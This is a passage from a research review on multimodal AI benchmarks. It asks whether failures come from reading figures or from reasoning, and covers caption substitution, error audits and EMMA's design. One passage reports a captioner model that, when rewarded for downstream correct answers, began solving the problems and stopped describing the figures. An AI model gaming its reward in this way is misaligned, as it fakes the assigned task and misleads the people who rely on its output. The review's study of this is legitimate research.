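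The effect of deleting the property is much harder to interpret, because it lowered the students' scores more than GPT-4V's. In the triangle problem, the three lengths do not determine AC unless AD is perpendicular to BC. If the diagram has no right-angle mark, the solver has to judge the angle by eye, and an angle of 85° instead of 90° at D would make AC about 17.9 instead of 17. Zhang and colleagues say that such properties can in theory be fully extracted from the diagram. The students' scores suggest that this was often difficult, so the vision-intensive version probably contains some problems harder for everyone.

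They conclude that models are moderately good at seeing implicit properties but struggle to read measurements from diagrams. Yet in their own step-based scores, GPT-4V lost 5.2 points when the implicit property was removed from the text and 5.8 when the measurements were moved into the diagram. Gemini Pro, Qwen-VL-Max and InternLM-XComposer2 lost more from the first change than from the second. The comparison with the students does support the claim that GPT-4V had some extra trouble with measurements in the diagram, since there it lost 7.0 points when they were moved and the students lost 2.6.

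Moving the measurements into the diagram still combines two tasks. The model has to read "15" and see that it belongs to DC, not BC. A model that reads print very well but can't match numbers to segments would show the same drop in accuracy as one that can't read the numbers.

The vision-only step mainly tests whether a model can read printed text, since sentences that were typed in the prompt now appear in the image. But it also leaves almost no typed prompt and makes the picture more crowded. If a model does worse, we would want to know how it does on the same sentences without the diagram.

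### Whole questions as screenshots

MMMU-Pro includes a similar test on college subjects. Yue and colleagues first filtered out questions that text-only models could answer. Annotators then displayed each of the 1,730 ten-option questions on a simulated screen and took a screenshot or photo, varying the backgrounds, fonts and font sizes. The model receives only this image. The screenshot setting counts for half of a model's official score.

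| Model (2024) | Typed question, ten options | Screenshot | Transcription accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.0% | 49.7% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.4% | 44.4% | 89.7% |
| InternVL2-Llama3-76B | 41.9% | 38.0% | 88.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 38.0% | 24.0% | 87.8% |

To test whether poor reading explained the drop in scores on screenshots, Yue and colleagues asked the models to transcribe the questions. They scored each transcript by counting the single-character edits needed to turn it into the original, dividing by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from one. LLaVA-OneVision-72B and InternVL2-Llama3-76B transcribed about equally well, but LLaVA-OneVision lost 14 points on screenshots and InternVL2 lost four.

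Telling the models to transcribe the question before solving it also hardly helped. GPT-4o scored 49.7% with the instruction and 49.4% without it, and LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 24.0% and 23.8%. Two other open models gained the most, about three points. Yue and colleagues infer that strong models can already extract the text, and that combining it with the rest of the image is harder.

The transcription result is a little weaker than it looks. The measure counts all characters equally, so a transcript that is 88% accurate may have lost a few commas or the minus sign that decides the answer. A model told to transcribe also still has the image and solves the problem in the same response, so this differs from giving it a clean typed question.

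Yue and colleagues then examined 60 of GPT-4o's errors on screenshots and classed 46% as reasoning errors, compared with 26% in an earlier analysis of MMMU. They see this as a sign that the screenshot setting makes reasoning harder. But the earlier errors came from an easier test, which had fewer answer options and included questions that the filter later removed, so the shift could have come from the questions. A sample of GPT-4o's errors on the same questions in typed form would have been a better comparison.

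They also noticed that GPT-4o wrote shorter answers to screenshots, and that more of the text described the image instead of analysing the problem. They suggested that visual processing distracts the model from reasoning. Two years later, this observation turned out to matter more than the transcription test.

### Typed and pictured text

In *Reading, Not Thinking* (March 2026), Sun, Yuan and colleagues gave seven models questions that consist only of words, either typed or drawn as black text on a white image. To separate reading from solving, they also asked the models either to transcribe the image and solve the problem in one response, or to transcribe it first and then solve the problem from the transcript alone. The table shows results for five of the models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems.

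| Model | Typed | Pictured | Transcribed and solved together | Solved from the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 77.9% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1% | 94.9% | 66.4% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 56.9% | 94.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8% | 8.1% | 75.9% | 55.1% |

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63 points lower when the text of the problems was shown as an image, but it recovered the whole loss when it solved them from its own transcript. It could therefore read the problems and solve them, but it did not work through them when they were shown as images. Its responses averaged 617 characters for typed problems and 32 for pictured ones, which leaves little room for calculation.

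Sun and colleagues conclude that models do worse on pictured text than on typed text mainly because images make them less likely to reason step by step, more than because they read the text poorly. To test this, they sorted 5,245 errors by type. Calculation errors made up 16.7% of errors on pictured text and 11.1% on typed text, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. This is consistent with models skipping their working. Transcription quality barely predicted accuracy across models and tasks, with a correlation of 0.163.

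The explanation does not fit every test. On MMLU, a broad set of knowledge questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 78.4% on typed questions, 73.6% from its transcripts and 71.0% from the pictures, so most of that smaller gap was already there after transcription. Transcription is not a perfect control either. GPT-5.2 could read the GSM8K problems, since it solved almost all of them from the images, yet it solved only 68.2% from its own transcripts. Pixtral-12B scored 3.8% on typed problems, which shows that a model may skip its working even without an image. The size of the gap therefore depends on how each model answers by default, and a prompt that asks for step-by-step working could change it a lot.

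Sun and colleagues also trained models to answer pictured problems with the solutions they had given when the same problems were typed. Training on GSM8K this way raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on pictured problems from 30.7% to 92.7% without changing the vision encoder, which is good evidence that the encoder was already passing on enough information. Training only the encoder also raised accuracy, to 85.3%, so the experiment does not locate the cause in one part of the network.

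The training did not significantly change scores on MMMU-Pro's screenshots, which contain real figures as well as text. Those scores moved by at most 1.33 points. Leaving out the working may explain much of the gap on word problems but little of the difficulty with college questions, although the team did not measure the length of the models' answers to the screenshots.

The way text is rendered as an image also affects accuracy. Changing the font moved accuracy by up to 38 points. Handwriting was the worst, although the two models tested on it transcribed no more than about 6% of the words incorrectly. On questions about research papers, nearly all the models did better with images of the original pages than with typed text, GPT-5.2 by 25 points. Sun and colleagues think this is because models see many such pages in training. A benchmark that draws its questions in an unusual style may therefore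 measure how familiar models are with that style.

*CrossMath* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026) controls for some of this. It presents the same problem as text, as an image or as both, and the images come in four styles: the original, one without borders, one with a coloured background and one with a different font and colours. If the text is complete, comparing text alone with text plus image shows whether the image helps or distracts, much like MathVerse's text-only and text-dominant versions. Comparing the styles shows how much of a drop in performance comes from how the image is drawn. The evaluation script allows up to 16,384 tokens per response, which is plenty of room for working. Xu and colleagues conclude that there is a reasoning gap between text and images.

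Other studies also find a gap, but its size varies greatly. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), the drop in score from typed to pictured text ranged from 31.0 points for one nine-billion-parameter model to 0.3 for a seven-billion-parameter one. *TokenSwap* (2026) reports an average gap of 10.1% for models trained to reason at length, and often more than 15% for others. This supports the idea that the gap arises partly because models skip their working, but it persists even in models that normally write their working out. *VisTIRA* (2026) found that GPT-5 solved 79.9% of 5,000 mathematics problems when they were typed and 73.9% when they were shown as images.

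*Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) used each model's own transcription as a control, as Sun and colleagues had done. All the models did worse on images than on typed text, although they could recover the problems from the images and solve them in typed form. The paper calls the remaining loss a reasoning-access gap, meaning that the model has the ability but does not fully apply it when the problem is given as an image.

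Typed text is not always the easier format. *SEAM* (2025) gives models the same content in words or symbols and as an image, and the images were often harder. But in a carbon-counting task, a model made errors on the typed version because it split the chemical notation incorrectly. Models also agreed with one another less on the images than on the text, so the image errors seem to vary from model to model.

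All of these comparisons put words into the picture, whereas *GSM8K-V* (2025) redraws word problems as scenes, so the solver has to find the quantities in the drawings. Gemini 3 Pro solved 95.7% of the typed problems and 59.1% of the drawn ones. Some of that loss may come from drawings that are less clear than the sentences they replace. Still, GPT-5.2 lost nothing on the same kind of problem when the picture contained the original sentences, so a strong model's score on pictured sentences is a poor guide to how well it reads a scene or a diagram. MathVerse comes closest to testing this kind of reading when it deletes the description, which is also the step where the models lost most compared with the students.

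## Whether models fail at reading figures or at reasoning

When a model does worse because a fact has moved from the text into the diagram, it may have failed to read the fact or failed to use it. Researchers try to separate these failures in two ways. In caption substitution, they replace the figure with a written description and ask a model to answer from text alone. In error analysis, they mark the step where each wrong solution failed. Most of the recent studies using either method attribute the failures to perception, but some of the largest effects they report depend on doubtful baselines.

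### The argument from captions

1. A text-only model that gets the question and a written description of the figure scores at least as high as a multimodal model that gets the figure.
2. The description contains only what the figure shows, and no part of the solution.
3. The text-only model would have failed without the description.
4. The two models reason equally well, and the test of the multimodal model was fair.
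5. So the questions needed the figure only for facts that words can convey, and the multimodal model lost its marks while extracting those facts.

The conclusion makes one claim about the questions and another about the model. Hao and colleagues relied on the first when they used captions to filter items for EMMA. The second also depends on the source of the description. If a stronger model wrote it, a gain suggests that the weaker model reads figures poorly. If the model did better with its own description, it could already read the facts from the figure but was failing to use them.

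### Captions from 2023 to 2025

In 2023, Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4 captions of MathVista's figures written by Bard, along with any text that a character-recognition program found in them. GPT-4's best score was 33.9%, compared with 29.2% without this help. Bard scored 34.8% with the figures themselves, and GPT-4V scored 49.9%. GPT-4V is the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, so the two probably reason about equally well, and the 16-point gap between them is a rough measure of what Bard's captions left out. The gain of about five points over the run without captions cannot be attributed to the captions alone, because GPT-4 reasoned in words in the 29.2% run and wrote Python programs in the 33.9% run.

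Two years later, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) used much better models to write the captions. In *CapGeo-Bench*, they had OpenAI's o3 and three other models describe geometry figures, then gave the descriptions to eight models to solve the problems, a set-up they call CapGeo. The table shows results with o3's captions on two versions of MathVerse: vision-only, where the whole problem is in the image, and vision-intensive, where the measurements stay in the text.

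| Answering model | Vision-only: image | Caption | Both | Vision-intensive: image | Caption | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 74.6% | 60.3% | 75.8% | 73.0% | 82.5% | 78.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.4% | 60.3% | 73.6% | 79.6% | 83.0% | 85.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.8% | 59.4% | 73.0% | 61.8% | 79.3% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 8.6% | 66.1% | 66.4% | 58.0% | 74.9% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, text only | – | 68.2% | – | – | 71.9% | – |
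| Qwen2.5-7B, text only | – | 63.3% | – | – | 65.9% | – |

The most striking result is Qwen2.5-VL-72B's jump from 8.6% to 66.4%, and two text-only models did about as well from the captions as the multimodal models. Li and colleagues conclude that perception, not reasoning, is the bottleneck in geometry. But on the vision-only problems, o3 scored 14 points lower with its own caption than with the image, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored six points lower.

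In physics, captions helped much less. *Multimodal Reasoning for Science* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry in a competition on SeePhys, a benchmark of physics questions from middle-school to doctoral level. On a sample of 200 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.0% and o3 55.5% with the figures. Answering from captions in a fixed format raised the best score to 61.5%. Stricter rules for writing the final answer raised it to 63.5%, and the full system, which also added the image back and had a second model review the answer, reached 66.0%.

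The first of those gains amounts to seven questions. A score on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the team tried more than a dozen set-ups on the same sample, so chance probably raised the best score a little. The quality of the captions mattered more than whether the model had them, and o3 scored only 32.0% when GPT-4o wrote them. On seven topics, including circuits, electromagnetic fields and projectile motion, answers from the image were more accurate than answers from captions.

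### How solid is the 8.6%?

Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score of 8.6% with the vision-only images is below MathVerse's chance level of 12.4%. The same model scored 58.0% when the measurements stayed in the text. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-Modal Reasoning*, tested it on the vision-only problems with a standard evaluation toolkit and got 47.3%. Even the three-billion-parameter model of the same family reached 28.8% in their tests. The 8.6% very probably comes from a fault in the set-up, perhaps the nearly empty prompt, which may also explain Claude 4 Sonnet's collapse on this version. Measured from 47.3%, the gain from captions would be about 19 points instead of 58.

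Other baselines for the same models are just as unstable. *From Seeing to Thinking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the comparisons below.

| Model and MathVerse version | With images, CapGeo | With images, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, vision-only | 8.6% | 47.3% (Gou and colleagues) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, vision-only | 7.1% | 41.0% (Gou and colleagues) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, vision-intensive | 43.3% | 26.4% (Wu and colleagues) |
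| Gemini 2.5 Pro, vision-intensive | 79.6% | 54.3% (SeePhys entry) |

The last row is the oddest. The SeePhys team also tested its method on MathVerse, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.4% in both papers when given the image and o3's captions. Captions raised its score by either 31 points or six, depending on which baseline we use. The difference between baselines is larger than many of the gains that researchers attribute to captions.

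### The control without an image or a caption

Li and colleagues recognised that a caption might only prompt a model to use what it already knew. As a control, they ran MathVerse's text-only version, which has no images or captions. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 62.2%, only four points below the 66.1% it scored on the vision-only problems with o3's captions. The gap was larger for the seven-billion-parameter model, which scored 51.3% against 61.9%. The team attributes these differences to the visual information in the captions.

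Four points would be a very small contribution, but the control cannot measure it because MathVerse's text-only version includes the typed description of the diagram, which is a kind of human-written caption. The 62.2% therefore shows that Qwen2.5-VL-72B does almost as well from the original wording as from o3's account of the picture, not that it could solve these problems from prior knowledge.

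This also changes how to interpret the large gain on the vision-only problems. Their images contain both the question and the diagram, so the caption has to supply both, and much of the gain could come from having the question as typed text. A fairer test of the diagram's share would withhold the image on the vision-intensive problems and compare the model's scores with and without a caption. With a caption, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 74.9% on them.

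### Captions that contain the solution

A describer who knows the question can begin to solve it and include conclusions in the caption along with what the figure shows. In the triangle problem used earlier, a caption might say that AD is 8, although that number does not appear in the diagram. On MathVerse's vision-only problems, the describer always sees the question because it is part of the image.

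Gou and colleagues trained a multimodal model to write captions for a text-only model and rewarded it whenever the text-only model answered correctly. The captioner soon began to solve the problems instead of describing the figures, and the share of its outputs that contained a real caption fell quickly. A penalty for correct answers without a caption kept that share above 95% for most of training.

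CapGeo did not reward o3 for this, and its evidence is ambiguous. On the vision-only problems, all eight models answering from o3's captions scored between 59% and 68%, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small text-only model, scored higher than o3. If the captions had contained only facts, we might expect the better reasoners to clearly outscore the others, as they did on the vision-intensive problems. The captions may have included some of the reasoning. They may also have left out a needed fact in about a third of the problems and made the rest easy for every model.

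Li and colleagues' other results make omissions quite likely. They collected 4,641 geometry figures from Chinese school textbooks, had people write a reference caption for each, and compared the facts in models' captions with the reference using F1, a score that penalises both missing and invented facts. o3 scored 38.4% averaged over shapes, relations and numbers, and 20.4% on numbers alone. Lengths and angles are printed near the lines they belong to, and models often matched them to the wrong lines.

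Keeping the question from the describer avoids the leak, but a general description may omit the detail that the question asks about. *Seeing Is Not Reasoning* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight open models the same general captions, written by InternVL3-14B, on nine benchmarks. One picture from CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes, contains a small yellow cube half hidden behind another object. The caption described the cube as apparently "cylindrical or rounded", and the model that relied on the caption answered "cylinder".

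In these tests, models scored clearly lower with captions than with images on CLEVR and on RefCOCO, which asks about a marked region of a photograph. They also scored lower with captions on RealWorldQA and on a route-planning test, but they scored under 10% on those even with the images. On MMMU, they did slightly better with captions than with images. That is weak evidence that the figures were needed only for perception, because the models averaged 46.5% with the images and 42.7% with neither images nor captions, so the images added little that a caption could replace. InternVL3.5-30B scored 45.3% with the images, about 57% with captions and about 48% with neither, which suggests that the images hurt its performance.

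A wrong caption can lower accuracy more than a missing one. On the vision-only problems, o3 scored 28.7% from captions written by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On the vision-intensive problems, it scored 75.4% from that model's captions alone but 46.6% when it also had the image. Li and colleagues suggest that strong models detect contradictions between the caption and the image, which confuse them. Even accurate cues may lower accuracy, as *Open Eyes, Then Reason* (2025) reports that supplying every visual cue for a problem lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 4.2%.

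### Better readers or better reasoners?

Captions also let researchers change the model that does the reasoning while keeping the one that reads the figures. Gou and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B write a caption and a tentative solution for each problem, then passed both to Qwen3-8B, a text-only model trained to reason at length. Before any further training, the average score over seven benchmarks rose from 42.0% to 47.5%. Since the same model was still reading the figures, the gain suggests that perception was not the only weak step.

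The gain varied widely by benchmark. Scores rose 14.6 points on MathVision, a set of competition problems, and 4.7 on MMMU, but slipped from 70.3% to 70.0% on MathVista. InternVL3-8B likewise gained 13 points on MathVision and lost two on MathVista. So weak reasoning lowered these small models' scores on competition problems but hardly affected those on MathVista.

Part of the gain may come from writing the description down. In *Caption This, Reason That*, Weng, Webb and colleagues (2025) had each model caption pictures of everyday objects in one conversation, then answer questions from its own captions in another. Models that had struggled with the pictures improved markedly. Weng and colleagues conclude that models often have more trouble combining visual information with reasoning than with seeing or reasoning alone. However, the captioning instructions asked for each object's category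 and location, the properties that the questions were about, so the models had some help in deciding what to write.

This result most directly undermines the inference that a model helped by captions had failed at perception. A model that improves when given its own captions had extracted the facts from the picture before it failed. The tests by Sun and colleagues fit the same pattern, since Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded on pictured arithmetic problems when given its own transcripts of them.

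### What training on perception changes

If perception is the bottleneck, training a model to see better should raise its scores substantially. Wu and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 examine the wrong answers of Qwen3-VL-8B on three visual mathematics datasets, and it attributed 86.9% of them to perception. They then trained models in stages, first on questions about visual details, then on text-only reasoning and finally on reasoning with images.

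For the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the full programme raised accuracy by 11.4 points on MathVerse's vision-intensive problems and by 7.4 on WeMath, another mathematics benchmark. Without the perception stage, the gains were 10.2 and 6.0, so that stage added only a little over one point on each. It helped more on photographs. When the team changed the order of the stages, average accuracy in visual mathematics fell from 42.3% to 37.7%. The reasoning stages also included figures, so they may have trained some perception.

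Gou and colleagues got a similar result. Training a model to write better captions helped when a separate model did the reasoning, but did not improve the captioner's own answers, which averaged 45.9% before the training and 44.7% after. In *Math Blind* (2026), models trained on the structure of diagrams improved by 79% at locating diagram elements, but by only 3% to 4% on reasoning benchmarks. The benchmarks may require perceptual skills other than locating elements. Still, if misreading caused nearly nine in ten errors, we would expect these interventions to have raised scores more.

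### An audit of middle-school problems

*Seeing Is Solving* (Croteau and Heffernan, 2026), a study in the Journal of Educational Data Mining, relied on people to classify the models' errors. It used 376 middle-school mathematics items whose figures contain information missing from the text. Six models attempted each item three times with the figure and three times without it. Three were reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and Grok 4), which work through a problem at length before answering, and three were not (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Grok 2 Vision).

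With the figures, the reasoning models o4-mini, o3 and Grok 4 solved 57.7%, 52.4% and 40.2% of the items in at least two of three attempts. The other three models solved between 34.0% and 42.6%. The reasoning models scored about 13 points higher on average, but with three models in each group, the study's statistical test could not have shown a reliable difference, however large the gap. Without the figures, the models declined to answer in 95% to 99% of attempts and were right in at most 2.7%. The response format let them mark a problem as unsolvable, which probably explains why they did not invent figures as the models in the Stanford study did.

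The audit covered the 83 items that at least one model in one group solved and no model in the other group ever did. Only reasoning models solved 68 of these. Croteau labelled one failed response from the other models for each of the 68 and found that 58 misread the figure, nine were refusals and one had a problem of explanation or format. On the remaining 15 items, which the reasoning models failed, seven of their responses misread the figure and eight were refusals.

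These counts describe why one group fails where the other succeeds. They leave out every item that both groups failed, which may well include those that require the hardest reasoning. Croteau and Heffernan treat the proportions as a description of this selected set, not as estimates for models in general.

The categories also favour this conclusion. Coders could classify a response as a misreading, a fault of explanation or format, a refusal, or free of error. No category covered a faulty inference from a correctly read figure, so coders had no obvious way to record one.

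One of their printed examples shows the effect. A graph plots a phone's charge, which stays at 100% until hour 2 and then falls to 40% at hour 4. The question asks for the discharge rate while the charge is falling, which is 30% per hour. GPT-4o read 100% at hour 1 and 40% at hour 4, and answered 20% per hour. Both readings are correct, but the calculation included an hour in which the charge was steady. The coders labelled the response a misreading. That label is defensible if reading a graph includes seeing where a line starts to fall, but another coder could as easily call the error a bad inference.

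### How well can annotators tell the difference?

Croteau and Heffernan began with seven detailed codes and merged them after trial coding because the raters disagreed over the subtypes of visual error. A second person coded only the 15 items that the reasoning models had failed. Agreement on the other models' responses to those items was 0.584 (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), below the 0.67 that researchers usually want even for tentative conclusions. The main result, 58 misreadings out of 68, comes from a single coder, who did not know which model had written each response.

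They labelled only the earliest failure in each response. If a model misreads a label and also uses the wrong formula, only the misreading counts, so a test that requires reading before reasoning will tend to produce perception errors. *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* (2023) avoids this by coding separately whether ChatGPT saw the graph correctly and whether it reasoned correctly. A regression then estimates how well each kind of mistake predicts a wrong answer.

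Automatic marking has a similar difficulty. MathVerse's step-based scoring uses GPT-4V as the judge, and the error analysis examined GPT-4V's own solutions. If the judge misreads a diagram in the same way as the solver, it will accept the misreading. Step-based scoring can still catch errors that a final answer hides. On the versions of the problems with the most text, Zhang and colleagues found that 15.3% of problems had a correct answer but partly or wholly wrong reasoning.

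The audit also found that reasoning models had misread the figure in 15 of their 68 correct responses. An error analysis of only wrong answers therefore misses some perception failures, and so does a benchmark score.

A more dependable way to classify an error is to correct one thing and see whether the answer changes. If a model fails with the figure but succeeds with an accurate description, the description supplied what the model lacked. Wu and colleagues selected their perception training data this way, keeping questions that two models got wrong from the photograph and right from its caption. In *Beyond Seeing* (2026), Croteau and Heffernan plan a similar comparison for mathematics, using the original figures, high-quality written descriptions, and programs that redraw the figures. Having people check the descriptions would reduce the risk that a description includes part of the solution.

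### Whether the balance has shifted

Published error counts cannot establish whether the main source of errors has shifted from reasoning to perception, because the studies differ in their questions, models, error categories and judges. For *SceMQA* (2024), a benchmark of college-entrance science questions, experts found that reasoning errors were the most common type, though misreadings were more frequent in mathematics than in the other subjects. In 2026, Wu and colleagues attributed most errors to perception.

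Tests that give the same model different inputs are more informative, and they suggest that whether reading or reasoning is the weaker step varies by model. On 200 problems from GeoQA, adding o3's captions raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 57.0% to 92.0%, so its main difficulty seems to have been reading the figures, if the baseline is sound. GPT-4o rose only from 61.0% to 63.0%, which points to weak reasoning. With the images alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored 90.0% and o3 92.5%, and captions added five and two points respectively, so the strongest models of 2025 had few errors of either kind left on such problems.

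On the harder exam problems of Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 had more trouble drawing intermediate conclusions than finding facts in the diagram. In physics, *A Dialogue-Based Framework for Correcting Multimodal Errors in AI-Assisted STEM Education* (2026) reports that three models averaged 96% on 100 text-only problems and did worse on 44 problems with figures. The two sets contain different problems, so the gap could come from differences in difficulty as well as from errors in reading the figures.

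As scores rise, faulty questions also account for a larger share of recorded errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts reviewed 250 physics questions, taken from four benchmarks, on which the original graders had rejected GPT-5.6 Sol's answers. After the review, 143 of the questions (57%) were excluded because the benchmark was at fault. An analyst who trusted the answer keys would have attributed those rejected answers to failures of reading, knowledge or reasoning.

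## EMMA's attempt to isolate reasoning with images

To find questions that test reasoning with images, Hao and colleagues removed existing benchmark items that models could answer when captions replaced the images. They sorted the remaining items by the skill each seemed to test, then collected or wrote more of the same kinds.

### The caption filter

The filter treats each candidate question in the same way:

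1. GPT-4o receives the figure and the question and writes a detailed description of the figure. Its prompt says not to answer the question.
2. Llama-3-70B, Qwen2-72B and GPT-4o each receive the question and the description, without the figure, and answer ten times.
3. If any of the three models is right at least five times, the team discards the question.

EMMA's filter is much stricter than MMMU-Pro's, which used no captions and dropped a question only if three of four models could answer it. But EMMA's filter also discards some questions that do need their figure. Suppose a question has four options and none of the three models can work out the answer. If they guess afresh each time, there is about a 22% chance that at least one of them is right at least five times out of ten. If each model instead repeats one fixed guess, the chance that at least one has picked the right option is about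 58%. A caption that gives away part of the solution can also cause a question that needs its figure to be discarded. Conversely, a caption that omits or misstates a fact the models need can keep a question in the benchmark even if an accurate reading of the figure would have been enough to answer it.

### How few science questions survived

Hao and colleagues filtered the physics problems in OlympiadBench (a set of olympiad questions), EXAMS-V (a multilingual set of exam questions) and MMMU, and 80 in total passed the filter. In chemistry, only 20 passed. Hao and colleagues do not report how many candidates they started with, so the pass rate is unknown. A low rate would suggest that the older benchmarks mostly test reading and reasoning on text.

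At least 60 of MMMU's chemistry questions passed MMMU-Pro's text-only filter, since MMMU-Pro took 60 questions per subject from those that passed, before a final review. If Hao and colleagues ran all of MMMU's chemistry questions through their own filter, at most 20 passed. As a rough bound, at least 40 questions that most text-only models got wrong would then each have been answered correctly by at least one model given a caption. Luck and EMMA's stricter rule explain some of that, but many of these questions probably needed their figure only for facts that GPT-4o could put into words.

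In mathematics, the number of questions left after filtering is no guide either. The team filtered MathVista and MathVision, then had GPT-4o sort the remaining questions into types, and people checked the result. GPT-4o's prompt included the option "none of the above", but every mathematics question in EMMA belongs to a named type, so the team presumably dropped the others.

### What the team added

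None of EMMA's 1,796 new items are in mathematics, and nearly two thirds are in chemistry.

| Subject | From existing sets | New | Skills tested (number of items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 892 | 0 | 3D simulation (275), 2D transformation (266), path tracing and change of view (127), counting objects in several steps (124), pattern inference (100) |
| Physics | 80 | 76 | combining forces and motions (47), 3D fields (37), problems with several visual steps (33), graphs (26), path tracing (13) |
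| Chemistry | 20 | 1,156 | recognising structures (474), counting bonds (456), simulating reactions (132), simulating reactions with pictures as options (105), graphs (9) |
| Coding | 0 | 564 | choosing the code for a chart (188), choosing the chart for some code (188), choosing a correction to the code (188) |

The new physics problems come from two teaching sites, Learn AP Physics and Khan Academy. Most of the chemistry items use "arrow-pushing" diagrams, in which curved arrows show how electrons move during a reaction. The team computed molecular properties with chemistry software, and chemistry PhD students worked out the results of reactions.

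For the coding items, the team started from 47 charts that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not reproduce properly after repeated prompting. The team made four versions of each chart and wrote 12 questions per set, so the 564 items are less varied than they would be if each came from a different chart.

Hao and colleagues describe running the caption filter on the 76 new physics problems but not on the new chemistry or coding items, which make up 62% of EMMA. They designed the chemistry items to resemble problems that survived the filter and the coding items to test visualisation skills. The claim that captions are not enough to solve these items therefore rests on their design rather than a test.

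### Scores in January 2025

Hao and colleagues use EMMA-mini, the subset with 100 items per subject, for most comparisons. The table shows the two best models at launch, both trained to reason at length before answering.

| Subject | Chance | Human experts | o1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 13.0% | 75.0% | 41.0% | 35.0% |
| Physics | 23.0% | 64.5% | 49.0% | 57.0% |
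| Chemistry | 27.0% | 86.0% | 40.0% | 41.0% |
| Coding | 28.0% | 85.5% | 53.0% | 41.0% |
| All | 22.75% | 77.75% | 45.75% | 43.5% |

Qwen2-VL-72B, the best of the other models, scored 37.25%, and the weakest scored within three percentage points of chance. Models came closest to the human experts in physics, largely because the experts also found it hard.

The team then tried to raise the scores by having a model answer each question up to 16 times and choosing one of the answers. Majority voting selects the most frequent answer. In the other two methods, a second model or the model itself picks the best answer, either by scoring them all or by comparing them in pairs, as in a tournament. GPT-4o gained at most 5.25 points, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gained at most 4.5. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gained 7.25 points from majority voting over 16 answers and reached 50.75%, five points above o1 and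 27 points below the experts.

With 16 attempts, the share of questions a model answered correctly at least once rose to between 74% and 81.5%, depending on the model. A blind guesser with four options would be right at least once in 16 tries about 99% of the time, so these figures do not show that the models often found the answer but could not pick it out. Even allowing for the questions without options, the models must have repeated the same wrong answers on many questions, and voting cannot correct that.

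### When writing out the steps helps

The team tested seven models with two prompts, one asking for only the answer and the other for a chain of thought. On the full benchmark, the chain of thought raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by about two points and left GPT-4o's almost unchanged. All four open models scored two to six points lower with it. The table shows five of the seven models on three types of mathematics item, with the direct-answer score first and the chain-of-thought score second.

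| Model | 2D transformation | 3D simulation | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27% → 27% | 18% → 22% | 49% → 60% |
| GPT-4o | 27% → 24% | 20% → 18% | 59% → 60% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25% → 23% | 21% → 27% | 38% → 38% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 25% → 19% | 20% → 16% | 78% → 78% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 29% → 22% | 22% → 13% | 81% → 76% |

Hao and colleagues conjecture that a chain of thought helps on tasks that can be solved in words, such as counting, and hurts on tasks that are hard to put into words, such as rotating or flipping a shape. The results fit this for 2D transformation but not for 3D simulation, where Claude and Gemini gained four and six points on problems that should be at least as hard to verbalise. With a chain of thought, all three commercial models also solved three to five more of the 47 physics problems about combining forces, probably because forces can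 be added algebraically. A simpler explanation for the open models' results is that they wrote poor chains of thought on most kinds of question.

One of the largest drops in score seems to come from a fault in the test. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 4.5 points on the full benchmark, but the whole loss came from recognising chemical structures, where its score fell from 54% to 22%, slightly below chance. It gained about a point on the rest of EMMA.

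Later work suggests that long written reasoning does help on EMMA, at least in models trained to produce it. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) prevented two such models from writing words that often signal reconsideration, such as "wait", "alternatively" and "check". The models lost 7.25 and 4.0 points on EMMA-mini, compared with at most 2.6 on MMMU, MMMU-Pro and MathVista. The banned list also included ordinary words such as "but" and "other", so part of the loss may come from clumsier writing.

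Results for small models point the other way. In *Video-FLAIR*, Kulkarni and Fazli (2026) tested a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that another team had trained to reason on every question. The training raised its MMMU score by five points but cut its EMMA score from 22.4% to 10.9%. Poor reasoning alone does not easily explain a score so far below chance, and the model may often have failed to give a valid answer. When Kulkarni and Fazli trained the same base model to choose between answering directly, reasoning briefly and reasoning at length, its EMMA score rose to 30.8%. More than half of that gain came from a first stage that taught it the response format.

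### How far the gap to people has closed

In April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 led Hao and colleagues' leaderboard for EMMA-mini. In conference slides that summer, Hao and colleagues reported that these models were more than 20 points behind the experts overall, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had overtaken the experts in physics. The gap in mathematics remained large, even though those questions need little specialist knowledge.

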